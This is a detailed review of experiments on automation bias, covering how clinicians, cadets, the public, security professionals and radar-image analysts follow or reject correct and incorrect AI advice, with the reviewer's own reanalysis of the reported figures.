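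When accuracy was considered alone, less accurate radiologists gained more, but the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). Among radiologists with similar calibration, those whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained 0.69 percentage points more (p = 0.005). Better calibration was also associated with a larger gain, by 0.49 points per standard deviation among radiologists with similar accuracy (p = 0.026). Both differences are large compared with the average gain of 0.52 points. Less accurate radiologists may therefore benefit more, provided they have a realistic idea of how often they are wrong.

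The evidence for this is still fragile. Martin did not preregister the analysis, and two other measures of calibration gave no significant result. In a subsample of 140 radiologists that probably resembles the 2024 sample, both relationships were in the same direction but neither was significant. The calibration measure may also partly reflect modesty. If two overconfident radiologists are equally accurate, the less confident one is better calibrated and may also be readier to take advice.

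### The AI's own errors

How much the AI helped depended far more on the accuracy of its prediction than on any characteristic of the radiologist. The AI reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points when its probability was within 20 points of the specialists' average. It increased their error by 1.5 points when its probability was 20 to 40 points off, and by 16.8 points when it was more than 80 points off.

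AI probabilities that were 20 to 40 points too high increased radiologists' error by 2.9 points, while those that were too low by the same amount reduced it by 2.7 points. One possible reason is that radiologists working alone tended to overestimate, so a low AI figure moved their estimates closer to the specialists'. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring how radiologists think from these averages. These results also don't establish that a missed finding is harmless, because the AI's largest underestimates seemed to increase error, though there were too few to be sure.

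In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues analyse the full experiment with 227 radiologists and offer an explanation for why there was no average gain. On two broad categories of finding, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists moved towards its predictions but gave them too little weight. They also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although its predictions came from the same X-ray. A shadow that resembles pneumonia can lead both the radiologist and the AI to the same error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

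The AI helped when radiologists were unsure and harmed their judgments when they were confident that nothing was there. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases would be better left to either the radiologist or the AI alone. One reason experience predicted so little could be that years of reading X-rays teach people to interpret shadows but give them little practice at weighing a machine's probability against their own.

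### Rating advice and following it

Radiologists may follow an AI's advice even when they think poorly of it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Six suggestions were right and two were wrong. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

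Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from an AI. The label had no significant effect on the other physicians' ratings or on either group's diagnoses.

| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| How much lower they rated wrong advice than right advice | 1.0 point | 0.4 points |
| Agreed with right advice | 90% | 75% |
| Agreed with wrong advice | 50% | 62% |
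| Fall in accuracy from right to wrong advice | 40 points | 38 points |

(The agreement rates are calculated from the published accuracy gaps and the shares of participants who followed both, one or neither of the wrong suggestions.)

The fall in the last row measures how readily people agree with advice in general, so it is misleading as evidence that expertise gave no protection. Participants said whether they agreed with the suggested diagnosis. Agreeing with right advice counted as correct, and so did disagreeing with wrong advice, whatever diagnosis the participant proposed instead. Someone who agreed with everything would score 100% on right advice and 0% on wrong advice, a fall of 100 points. The two groups were about equally ready to agree.

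Radiologists agreed with right advice 41 percentage points more often than with wrong advice, compared with only 13 points for the other physicians. This supports the checking view, since the group with more task skill was much better at telling good advice from bad. Even so, the radiologists accepted half of the wrong suggestions. Nobody diagnosed the cases without advice, so it is unclear how many of those errors the advice caused.

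Gaube and colleagues call people "susceptible" if they followed both wrong suggestions, as 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians did. No characteristic they measured, including years of practice, significantly predicted who was susceptible. But two cases are too few to identify a susceptible person. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of following each wrong suggestion, about 25% would follow both and 25% would follow neither. The observed figures were both 28%, so most of what the researchers were trying to predict may have been luck.

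Participants may have rated AI lower because they had seen it give wrong advice. The label barely affected ratings in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), a later experiment that used the same materials but gave only correct advice. Opinion and behaviour also differed in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study mainly of nurses. Participants trusted wrong recommendations less but still accepted half of them.

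### Skill, training and age in wound care

In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues (2024) simultaneously tested several possible predictors of following wrong advice. In Germany, 133 nurses and 77 physicians checked photographs of chronic wounds for maceration, in which moisture softens the skin at the wound's edge. They judged six images without AI, then six with an AI's suggestions, three of which were wrong. The researchers had not warned them that the AI could be wrong.

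Holding the other predictors constant, participants who had judged all six unaided images correctly agreed with wrong suggestions about 12 percentage points less often than those who had judged three correctly. Those with certified training in wound care agreed a further 12 or 13 points less often, and physicians a further nine points less often. People who found the system more useful agreed with its errors more often. Age made no difference (p = 0.99).

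As with the airport screeners, agreement partly reflects skill, because weaker participants would have made more of the same mistakes without the AI. The six-image test also measured skill only roughly, so training and profession may have predicted agreement partly because they reflected skill that the test missed. Neither problem makes age more informative, so a manager choosing whom to trust with this AI would have learned more from people's training than from their age.

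### Why seniority protects in some studies

Senior or more highly trained people also coped better with wrong advice in experiments other than those on mammograms, brain scans and limb X-rays. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025) examined the diagnosis of middle-ear infections using an index on which values above 1 mean that the AI is misleading clinicians. The index fell from 1.4 for medical students to 0.9 for doctors with at least 11 years' clinical work. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), inaccurate AI predictions lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points among 191 physicians and by 18 points among 66 advanced practice providers, who have less medical training. This study had an unaided baseline, so the difference between the two groups is better evidence about L than most.

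Such results can be compatible with the null result among the 140 radiologists, because serious AI errors were rare in that study. CheXpert was within 20 points of the specialists on about 82% of judgments. On the remaining 18%, its larger errors increased radiologists' error by about 2.6 points on average (calculated by subtraction). If those errors had harmed junior readers twice as much as senior ones, the juniors' overall gain would have been only about 0.3 points lower than the seniors', a difference the study could easily have missed. In the sham mammogram experiment, the researchers made 30% of the test suggestions wrong and scored those images separately, so a difference in readers' resistance to wrong suggestions was much easier to see.

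Experienced readers may also resist correct advice, which would cancel out the benefit of resisting wrong advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) had 223 dermatologists classify 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with an AI that was wrong on five. More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI slightly less. They were more likely to keep a correct judgment when the AI was wrong, but less likely to correct their own mistake when it was right. Accuracy rose by 0.7 percentage points for those with up to five years' experience and by 1.1 for the rest, but the difference was not significant. In the net-effect formula, experience seems to have reduced both G and L.

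The doctors in the ear-infection study did not face this trade-off. A second index, which measured how much they stuck to wrong diagnoses despite the AI, also fell with experience. They had apparently become better at judging when to follow the AI, whereas the dermatologists had mainly become harder to persuade.

How much readers learn from years in the job probably depends on the task. The two groups of dermatologists were almost equally accurate without AI, at 63.5% and 64.1%, so the senior group was no better equipped to check the advice. Practice may do little to make lesions easier to judge from photographs. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis of early allograft dysfunction* (2025), six radiologists used ultrasound images and clinical data to judge whether a transplanted organ was working poorly. The senior radiologists were not significantly more accurate without AI, and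 they gained more from using it. Six readers are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that a senior reader can be a novice at a particular task. Gaube and colleagues found large effects of wrong advice on two cases with abnormalities in places where readers often miss them, such as behind the heart. Learning to check those places would help protect a reader from wrong advice in a way that years spent on other kinds of image would not.

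Small groups of readers may exaggerate the disagreement. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025), a systematic review, found several studies in which less experienced readers gained more from AI, but many had only one reader at a given experience level. Such a study can't separate the effect of seniority from the habits of one person. Researchers also define junior and senior differently. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (2026), a meta-analysis of lung-nodule studies, reports sensitivity gains of 17 percentage points for junior readers and 11 for senior ones, but warns against comparing the two figures because the definitions varied and only one study supplied the figure for seniors.

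Yu and colleagues recommend measuring each radiologist's response to an AI on a representative set of cases before deciding who should have it. This avoids using seniority as a stand-in for skill, but it takes a lot of data. Even with 60 patients and 15 findings per patient, they had to adjust individual results towards the average to avoid mistaking luck for a real gain, so a test with a dozen images would sort radiologists largely by chance.

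## Military cadets and members of the public identifying aircraft

Two experiments used the same aircraft-identification task to test whether familiarity with AI changes how people respond to its advice. In the first, which involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, people with a moderate AI background changed their answers on an AI's advice slightly more often than those with very little or a great deal. In the second, cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as members of the public of similar age and education. The researchers attribute this difference to the cadets' education and knowledge of AI, but the data are only weak evidence for that explanation, though they are good evidence that the difference exists.

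### The aircraft task

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, the preprint of a 2024 journal article, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked people to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. Participants could tell by three features: wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. They practised on five clear images with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then had either seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten test images. Some features were partly hidden in the five easier images, and one feature was completely hidden in the five harder ones.

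After giving a first answer, participants usually received advice and could keep or change their answer. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and had to keep their first answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Some advisers had "undergone extensive testing and training" on such images, and others were "still undergoing testing".

The experimenters randomised whether the advice was right, regardless of how they had described the adviser. Every type of adviser was therefore right about half the time, which is no better than chance in a two-way choice. Nothing in the descriptions suggested to participants that the advice was so unreliable.

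### Switching and AI background

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1. The score combined answers to two quiz questions about AI, exposure to AI (through news, friends or work), and experience with programming and AI applications. They then estimated how often people at each level switched their answer after AI advice.

| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
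| Exposure to AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

They interpret the curve as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with the least AI background are wary, those with a little overestimate how well they understand AI and trust it too much, and those with a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

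The curve is less certain at high background scores than the table suggests. The 16% for combined background seems to be the model's estimate for a score of 1, which nobody achieved. At the highest actual score, 0.86, the published coefficients give about 19%, roughly the same as for people with no background. Few people scored near 0.86, and three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31.

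The curve also shows how often people switched, but not how often they were wrong to. Because the advice was right half the time, switching 25% of the time is not necessarily too trusting, nor is 20% necessarily too wary. Horowitz and Kahn's separate analysis of people who had done poorly in practice is more informative. It covers only switches that either corrected a mistake or introduced one. The share that corrected a mistake rose from around 50% for people with little AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. People who were guessing and switched at random would have scored 50%, so those with more background seem to have been better at choosing when to switch. However, people who know more about AI may simply be better at tasks like this one.

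Other research complicates the finding about people who know least about AI. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who know less about AI are typically more open to using it, partly because it seems magical to them. The two findings may be compatible, because Tully and her colleagues describe the link as depending on whether a task seems to require distinctly human qualities, and comparing wing shapes hardly does.

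The Dunning–Kruger label can also mislead, because it usually refers to people who overestimate their own skill, whereas Horowitz and Kahn describe overconfidence in the machine, which they inferred from switching rather than measured directly. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice that they should have accepted. This suggests that overconfidence can make people rely on a machine less as well as more.

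AI background was one of several influences on switching. Participants switched about three or four percentage points more often on the harder images. They also switched more often when the adviser had completed its testing, although this made little difference to people with below-average trust in AI. People followed the human analyst more than the AI when the adviser was well tested, but followed the AI more when the adviser was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may consider even an unfinished algorithm better than an inexperienced analyst.

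### Commission errors among cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets. They had invited all 529 students on a compulsory international relations course and offered a tiny bonus towards the course mark. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Public | Cadets |
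|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2022 | 2025 |
| Women | 57% | 28% |
| Education in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 36% | 59% |
| AI background score | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of easier rounds with any AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
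| Did not switch to correct AI advice, share of easier rounds with any AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The two sets of commission rates come from the same experiment but have different denominators. The public made 143 commission errors in 1,592 rounds, and the cadets made 20 in 516. These round totals match the number of easier rounds in which people received any AI advice. The advice was correct in about half of those rounds, so people could not have made a commission error in them. Dividing the errors by the other half of the rounds gives 143 ÷ 796, or 18%, for the public and 20 ÷ 258, or 8%, for the cadets.

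The regression model used only rounds with wrong advice, which is why its estimates are about twice the headline rates. Its estimates are more useful for judging how often wrong advice misleads people. The 95% confidence intervals are 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets. The model also accounts for each person having judged several images.

These rates probably understate the gap between the cadets and the public. Wrong advice can make people switch to a wrong answer only if their first answer was right, and the cadets were probably right more often. If both groups' first answers were as accurate as their practice answers, wrong advice led the public to change about 35% of their correct answers and the cadets to change about 10% of theirs.

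The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had completed its testing and 4.6% when it had not, while the public's rates were almost identical (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group. (These rates come from the paper's text. Its summary tables give overall switching rates of 23% for the public and 14% for cadets, about twice those in the text, and do not explain the difference.)

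Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of "justified confidence", meaning that cadets match their trust to a system's actual accuracy. Preferring a well-tested adviser is sensible in real life, but in this experiment the well-tested advisers were no more accurate than the others, so the preference could not have improved the cadets' answers. The preference shows that the cadets responded to a description of accuracy. Testing whether they can recognise accuracy itself would require advisers that differ in accuracy.

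### Rejecting correct advice

Kahn and colleagues had expected cadets to show less algorithm aversion too, because their training encourages them to use decision-support systems. But by their measure, the two groups were almost equally averse, at 44.4% and 45.1%. The researchers conclude that whatever protects cadets from wrong advice does not make them more willing to accept correct advice, and that following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice may need different remedies.

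People can avoid commission errors simply by becoming reluctant to change any answer, as the experienced dermatologists seem to have done, but they will then also reject more good advice.

But the figures do not show that the cadets were as averse to the AI's advice as the public was. Kahn and colleagues counted people as rejecting correct advice if they did not switch to it. The count apparently includes people who had no reason to switch because they had already given the same correct answer as the AI.

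The size of the figures supports this reading. The advice was correct in about half the rounds, and even people who were guessing would have been wrong in only half of those, so they could have rejected advice they needed in at most about 25% of rounds. For cadets answering as accurately as they did in practice, the maximum would be about 12%. If nobody in either group had ever switched, this measure of aversion would have been about 50% for both, so very little can be learned from two similar figures near 45%.

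*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes a better measure, which counts a rejection of correct advice only when the person's first answer was wrong. Even under the older "traditional" approach, a person who answers correctly and keeps that answer after correct advice has relied on the AI appropriately.

The practice scores give a rough estimate of the better measure, the share of needed advice that each group rejected. Members of the public received correct advice in about 800 of the easier rounds. If they were as accurate in those rounds as in practice, they needed the advice in about 380. They switched to the correct answer in about 80, so they rejected roughly four-fifths of the advice they needed. On the same assumption, the cadets needed correction in about 60 of 260 rounds and accepted it in about 30, so they rejected roughly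 half.

The estimate for cadets is very uncertain. It assumes that exactly half the advice was correct, and a chance difference of ten rounds could move the result to about a third or two-thirds. Time pressure may also have made their first answers less accurate than in practice. Still, the estimate is weak evidence for the researchers' original expectation that cadets would be less averse, and the evidence that the groups were equal is no stronger.

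Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that refusing to switch may reflect confidence in the first answer rather than distrust of the AI. A cadet who has clearly seen the tail and wing tips has good reason to keep an answer, no matter who disagrees.

### Possible reasons for the gap

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". Kahn and colleagues suggest that this education and military training in decision-making made the cadets better at using advice, but say they cannot prove it. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), makes a stronger claim, but the experiment included no cadets without the training and did not test anyone before and after it.

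Familiarity with AI does not appear to explain the gap between cadets and civilians. The regression, which controlled for AI background, trust in AI, practice score, age and sex, estimated rates of 18.2% and 8.3%, almost the same as those calculated directly from the counts. AI background also did not predict commission errors.

Familiarity may still play a role despite that null result, because the model could detect only a steady rise or fall with AI background and might have missed a curve like the one in the larger study. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), a separate survey of students doing programming tasks, also found that nothing measured beforehand predicted over-reliance, but students who knew more about programming were more likely to rely on the AI appropriately. Their programming knowledge helped them check the AI's suggestions, whereas knowing what machine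 learning is does not help people identify aircraft.

Kahn and colleagues also argue that the cadets, who have higher AI background scores, are further along the curve towards good calibration. The raw data from the nine countries support this, because switching peaked at a score of about 0.2, which would put the cadets' average of 0.41 well past the peak. But in the model that controls for other characteristics, the coefficients put the peak at about 0.42, so the cadets would be almost exactly where people switch most. The comparison is approximate because the researchers changed how they weighted the score for the second study.

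### Skill at telling the aircraft apart

The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice images right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. When two independent judges disagree about a two-way choice, the more accurate one is more likely to be right. Someone who is right 52% of the time should therefore defer to almost any competent adviser, while someone who is right 77% of the time should defer only to an adviser who is more accurate than that. So the public may have had good reason to switch their answers more often, even if they trusted AI no more than the cadets did.

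Less accurate judges also lost less accuracy by switching their answers. When the advice was right half the time, switching lowered the expected accuracy of an answer to 23% for a judge who was right 77% of the time, and to 48% for one who was right 52% of the time.

Skill could still explain some of the gap that remained after controlling for practice score, because five practice images measure skill very crudely. In the nine-country sample, the average score was 2.65 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 1.21. If everyone had been equally skilled, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.12. Luck therefore accounted for roughly four-fifths of the variance, so controlling for these scores removes only a small part of the influence of skill.

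In the larger study, each additional correct practice answer went with 1.1 percentage points less switching after AI advice. The cadets averaged 1.25 more correct answers than the public, which would account for only 1.4 points of the nine-point gap between the groups' switching rates in the summary tables. Correcting for luck in the practice scores raises this estimate about fivefold, to roughly seven points. That is probably too high, because participants saw their results, and a lucky score may have made them more confident and less likely to switch.

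Skill, and not just guessing, probably explains some of the gap, but it is unclear how much. In the easier rounds, the public switched to a wrong answer 143 times and to a right one about 80 times. People who were just guessing would have done each about equally often, because their first answers would have been wrong as often as right. The imbalance suggests that about two-thirds of the public's first answers were right. Perhaps many participants had learned the three features by the end of practice, so that their average practice score understates their skill in the test.

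### Other differences between the groups

The cadets were Americans admitted to a selective academy, while the public group came from nine countries and had attended universities of all kinds. The cadets may also have taken the task more seriously than the survey panel did. If a quarter of the public had picked both answers at random and the rest had behaved like cadets, the public's switching rate would have been 23%, matching the summary table. Their commission rate on wrong advice would have been about 12%, which would explain around two-fifths of the gap between the cadets' rate and the public's actual rate of 18%.

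The three years between the surveys make familiarity especially hard to assess. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the cadets answered in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that little had changed for the average person, particularly outside the United States, but this is doubtful for young Americans. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the share of US adults under 30 who had used ChatGPT rose from 33% in 2023 to 58% in 2025.

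A public sample from 2025 would probably have had a higher AI background score, but it is hard to say whether it would have made more or fewer commission errors. The likelihood of switching rises on the researchers' curve as background goes from very little to moderate, which could have made the gap larger. But people who had caught chatbots making mistakes might have become more careful.

A stronger test of West Point's education would give the task to cadets when they arrive and again when they graduate, and to students at similarly selective civilian universities over the same period. It would also need far more than five practice images to separate the effects of education and skill.

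### From cadets to military analysts

In the 2023 paper, Horowitz and Kahn justified testing the public by saying they had no reason to expect military personnel to perform differently on this task. The cadets were much more accurate in practice and made fewer than half as many commission errors, which undermines that argument. But cadets are not a good substitute for the wider military either. Horowitz told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". They are also students who have not spent years identifying aircraft or reading images, so the comparison provides no evidence about professional experience.

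Serving personnel may respond differently to AI when lives are at stake. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes an experiment on decisions to approve strikes, published in a journal as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. They were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from the system than when it came from human officers, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. The difference disappeared when they received more detailed information.

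Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias in that experiment. However, he describes a difference in approval rates between human and machine intelligence, not between right and wrong recommendations, so it is unclear whether the extra caution was justified. The cadets, by contrast, treated human and AI advisers alike, but they were classifying pictures for a survey, where mistakes would not cause deaths.

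Neither aircraft experiment tested omission errors. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so there were no rounds in which they might have missed an enemy aircraft because the AI had not flagged it. Every image also showed one aircraft in plain view, whereas an analyst examining a photograph of an airfield has to find the aircraft before classifying them.

The commission rates also come only from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the three features. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds because one feature was completely hidden and participants could not verify the answer. Camouflage or shadow often hides the feature an analyst needs, and it is unknown whether the cadets would have resisted wrong advice equally well in those conditions.

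## Security professionals and imagery analysts as test subjects

A few experiments have tested people who already do security or intelligence work. US national security professionals gave little weight to advice on their forecasts, whether from an algorithm or from people. Israeli radar-image analysts changed their reports considerably when a detector marked vehicles for them. But no published experiment appears to have shown both correct and incorrect detections to experienced and inexperienced imagery analysts, so the evidence that experience protects people from wrong cues comes from other occupations.

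### Forecasting advice for national security professionals

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, recruited 70 national security professionals through email lists on national security. Most worked for the US government as employees or contractors. Their average age was 46, and 67 were men. The comparison group was 301 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers classed the professionals as experts by occupation rather than by measured skill. The professionals reported making forecasts at work more often than the lay people did, but the averages were only 3.7 and 2.3 on a seven-point scale.

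Participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph. They then estimated the chances that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of that year, and that Britain would formally start leaving the European Union before July 2017. After each answer, they received advice and could revise. The advice was the same number for everyone, but some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

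The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first gives Tesla a 60% chance, sees advice of 20% and settles on 50%. The person has moved 10 points out of a possible 40, so the weight on advice is 0.25. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully.

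Lay people gave more weight to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave it less than the usual weight of about 0.30 in such experiments, whether or not they thought it came from an algorithm, and their difference from lay people was statistically significant (p < 0.001). They therefore discounted advice in general rather than algorithms in particular, and did not give algorithms the extra weight that lay people did. The West Point cadets likewise changed their answers less often than civilians, whoever the adviser was.

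The professionals' and lay people's forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the lay people's were more accurate when it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the algorithm's advice made the professionals less accurate. They scored each forecast with a Brier score, an error measure that runs from 0 for someone certain and right to 2 for someone certain and wrong. A forecast of 50% scores 0.50.

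| Event | Advice | What happened | Error of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 cars | 20% | No | 0.08 |
| Sanctions over a cyber attack | 12% | Yes | 1.55 |
| Britain formally starts to leave the EU | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

The advice had an average error of 0.68, so a person who adopted it on all three questions would have done worse than one who answered 50% each time. Following it more closely could still have helped people whose first forecasts about Tesla or Britain were far off, but it must have hurt most people on the sanctions question. Luck also played a large part because there were only three events. Tesla fell 3,770 cars short of the threshold, and the sanctions came on 29 December. The experiment is good evidence that the professionals discounted advice, but much weaker evidence that doing so makes professionals less accurate in general.

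The experiment also tested numerical forecasting rather than detection. An analyst can check a detection box by looking at the image, but the professionals could not check a forecast of 20% that way. They also had to give their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas an analyst often sees the boxes as soon as the image opens.

### Radar-image analysts with a detector

The most direct evidence comes from analysts who read synthetic aperture radar images. This radar combines echoes collected along the path of an aircraft or satellite to imitate a very large antenna, which produces detailed images from far away in any weather. The images don't look much like photographs. They contain bright speckles and distort the sizes of objects, so even specialists struggle to identify vehicles.

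Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) tested 12 expert analysts from the Israeli Air Force in *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, a mix of targets and distractors, and the analysts clicked on every object they thought was a target. In half the blocks of images, red boxes simulated a detector's output. Either 80%, 50% or 33% of the boxes were on real targets, and the researchers told the analysts the percentage. Each block with boxes had a matching block of the same images, mirrored and without boxes, so the experiment had the unaided baseline that many studies of radiologists lack.

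| Share of boxes on real targets | Targets marked, without boxes → with boxes | Distractors marked, without boxes → with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% → 71% | 18% → 27% |
| 50% | 69% → 69% | 24% → 23% |
| 33% | 66% → 52% | 26% → 21% |

With the best detector, analysts found more targets but also reported more distractors. With the worst, they became more cautious, missing about 14 more targets per hundred while wrongly reporting only five fewer distractors per hundred. Setter and colleagues conclude that the detector's reliability changed how readily analysts said "target" but not how well they told targets from distractors. Certified airport screeners had also reported more when using an aid, with little gain in sensitivity (d′).

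The conclusion is better supported for the two better detectors than for the worst one. When calculated from the average rates, d′ barely changes with those two but falls from 1.06 to 0.87 with the worst, which was right a third of the time. The paper's own d′ figures don't settle the question, because the differences in its table have the opposite sign from the scores they are supposed to compare. A fall of 0.2 among 12 analysts could also be chance.

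If the fall is real, the worst detector lowered the analysts' score even though they knew it was poor. They would have kept their unaided score by ignoring the boxes. Apparently, either they could not ignore them, or their doubts about the boxes kept them from reporting vehicles they would otherwise have reported. The published rates combine boxed and unboxed vehicles, so they cannot show which happened.

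A follow-up, *An Examination of SAR Image Interpretation Aids* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2008), partly separates them. It was designed to compare two on-screen magnifiers, which made no difference to accuracy. Its 25 participants were soldiers, officers and students in the military reserves, all with a background in reading radar images. The targets were a tank and two kinds of armoured vehicle, and the distractors were a truck and a bulldozer. The simulated detector marked 80% of the targets, and 80% of its marks were on targets.

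The analysts reported 84% of the targets and about 40% of the distractors that the automated detector had marked, so they did not simply copy its detections. Their overall reporting rates, about 79% for targets and 26% for distractors, allow an estimate of how often they reported unmarked vehicles.

| | Detector marked it | Detector did not mark it (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Reported 84% of the time | Reported 59% of the time |
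| Distractor | Reported 40% of the time | Reported 21% of the time |

(The 21% assumes that the five kinds of vehicle were equally common. Other plausible mixtures change it by a point or two.)

A wrong mark seems to have roughly doubled the chance that an experienced analyst would report a truck or bulldozer as a target. Among the screeners who searched electrical goods for bombs, a wrong frame added only four or five percentage points, perhaps because a harmless kettle is easier to dismiss than a real vehicle of the wrong kind. The imagery analysts also missed about 41% of the targets that the detector had left unmarked, compared with 16% of those it had marked. These differences combine the marks' benefits and harms, because no analyst in their study read the images without a detector.

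The analysts and the detector together were hardly more accurate than the detector alone, which led Setter and colleagues to check whether the analysts were just copying its marks. An analyst and a detector with different weaknesses should do better together than either does alone. These analysts often overruled the detector, but doing so introduced errors about as often as it corrected them.

Reference pictures did not help the analysts better judge when to overrule the detector. In half the blocks, analysts could click on a vehicle to open a window with a photograph, a radar image and sketches of each of the five types. Their rates of correct and wrong reports were practically the same with and without this window. The window's design may partly explain this result, because when an analyst clicked on a distractor that the detector had wrongly marked, the window first showed a randomly chosen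 target, and the analyst had to scroll to find the right picture.

Nine analysts repeated a shorter version while the researchers tracked their eyes. The analysts looked longer at marked vehicles than at unmarked ones, and never looked at about 6% of the vehicles, although they were told to examine every one. The attention view would predict both results, but skipping can't explain most of the missed targets. Even if every skipped vehicle was unmarked, analysts skipped only about 15% of the unmarked vehicles, and they missed about 41% of the unmarked targets. In most cases they seem to have looked at the target and decided it wasn't one. Some would have made the same decision without a detector, since targets in radar images are hard to recognise, and others may have taken the missing mark as evidence that the vehicle wasn't a target.

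*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance*, by See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), reports an older American experiment with a similar task. Twelve volunteers at an Air Force base looked for a Scud missile launcher in radar images. None had operational experience with radar, though nine had taken part in earlier studies with such images. Every image contained the launcher, and the aided images also had four boxes marking possible targets. In two-thirds of the aided images, one box was on the launcher, and in the rest all four were wrong.

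Overall, the boxes made the volunteers more confident but no more accurate and no faster. When all four boxes were wrong, the volunteers did worse than they had with no boxes. Since the aid was right about the launcher two times in three and the net effect was close to zero, a wrong set of boxes must have reduced accuracy by roughly twice as much as a right set increased it. The experiment with Israeli analysts had no novice group, and these volunteers are a poor substitute for one because the two experiments used different targets, boxes and measures of success.

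### What analysts do better than novices

Whether an analyst can check an automated detection depends on what kind of expertise the analyst has. *Effects of Professional Visual Search Experience on Domain-General and Domain-Specific Visual Cognition*, a study from Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, compared eight professional radar-image analysts with eight radar engineers and eight novices. The engineers see such images regularly but do not analyse them for a living. None of the participants had an automated aid.

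The analysts were faster and more accurate at finding targets in radar images. They were also faster at two searches unrelated to radar, in which they looked for a letter among other letters. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they mentally rotated shapes or remembered positions, or in how much they could take in at a glance, but groups of eight are too small to rule out moderate differences on these tests. So the analysts' advantage seems to lie in searching, and some of it carries over to unfamiliar material. Years of practice may have produced it, or people who search quickly may be more likely to become analysts and stay in the job.

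Eye-tracking at the same laboratories suggests that analysts also search differently from novices. In *Using Eye Tracking Metrics and Visual Saliency Maps to Assess Image Utility*, Matzen, Haass and colleagues compared where people looked in radar images with computed maps of the areas that stand out most. They describe striking differences between professionals and novices in how gaze related to the maps. The finding has some bearing on automated cues, because a red box stands out more than anything else in a grey radar image. Experiments could test whether people who have learned to search by meaning are less drawn to such a box, but the Sandia images contained no boxes.

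*Performance and confusion effects for gist perception of scenes* (2025), a British study by Skog, Schofield and Meese, found a narrower expertise. Experts in aerial images and novices categorised scenes photographed from above and from the ground, and the experts did better only on the views from above. Both groups mostly confused the same categories with one another, and the researchers conclude that this kind of expertise is largely "a matter of degree rather than kind". When novices did worse on aerial views, it was usually because they mistook a natural scene for a man-made one. A person makes the same mistake by accepting an automated detection that labels a boulder as a man-made object.

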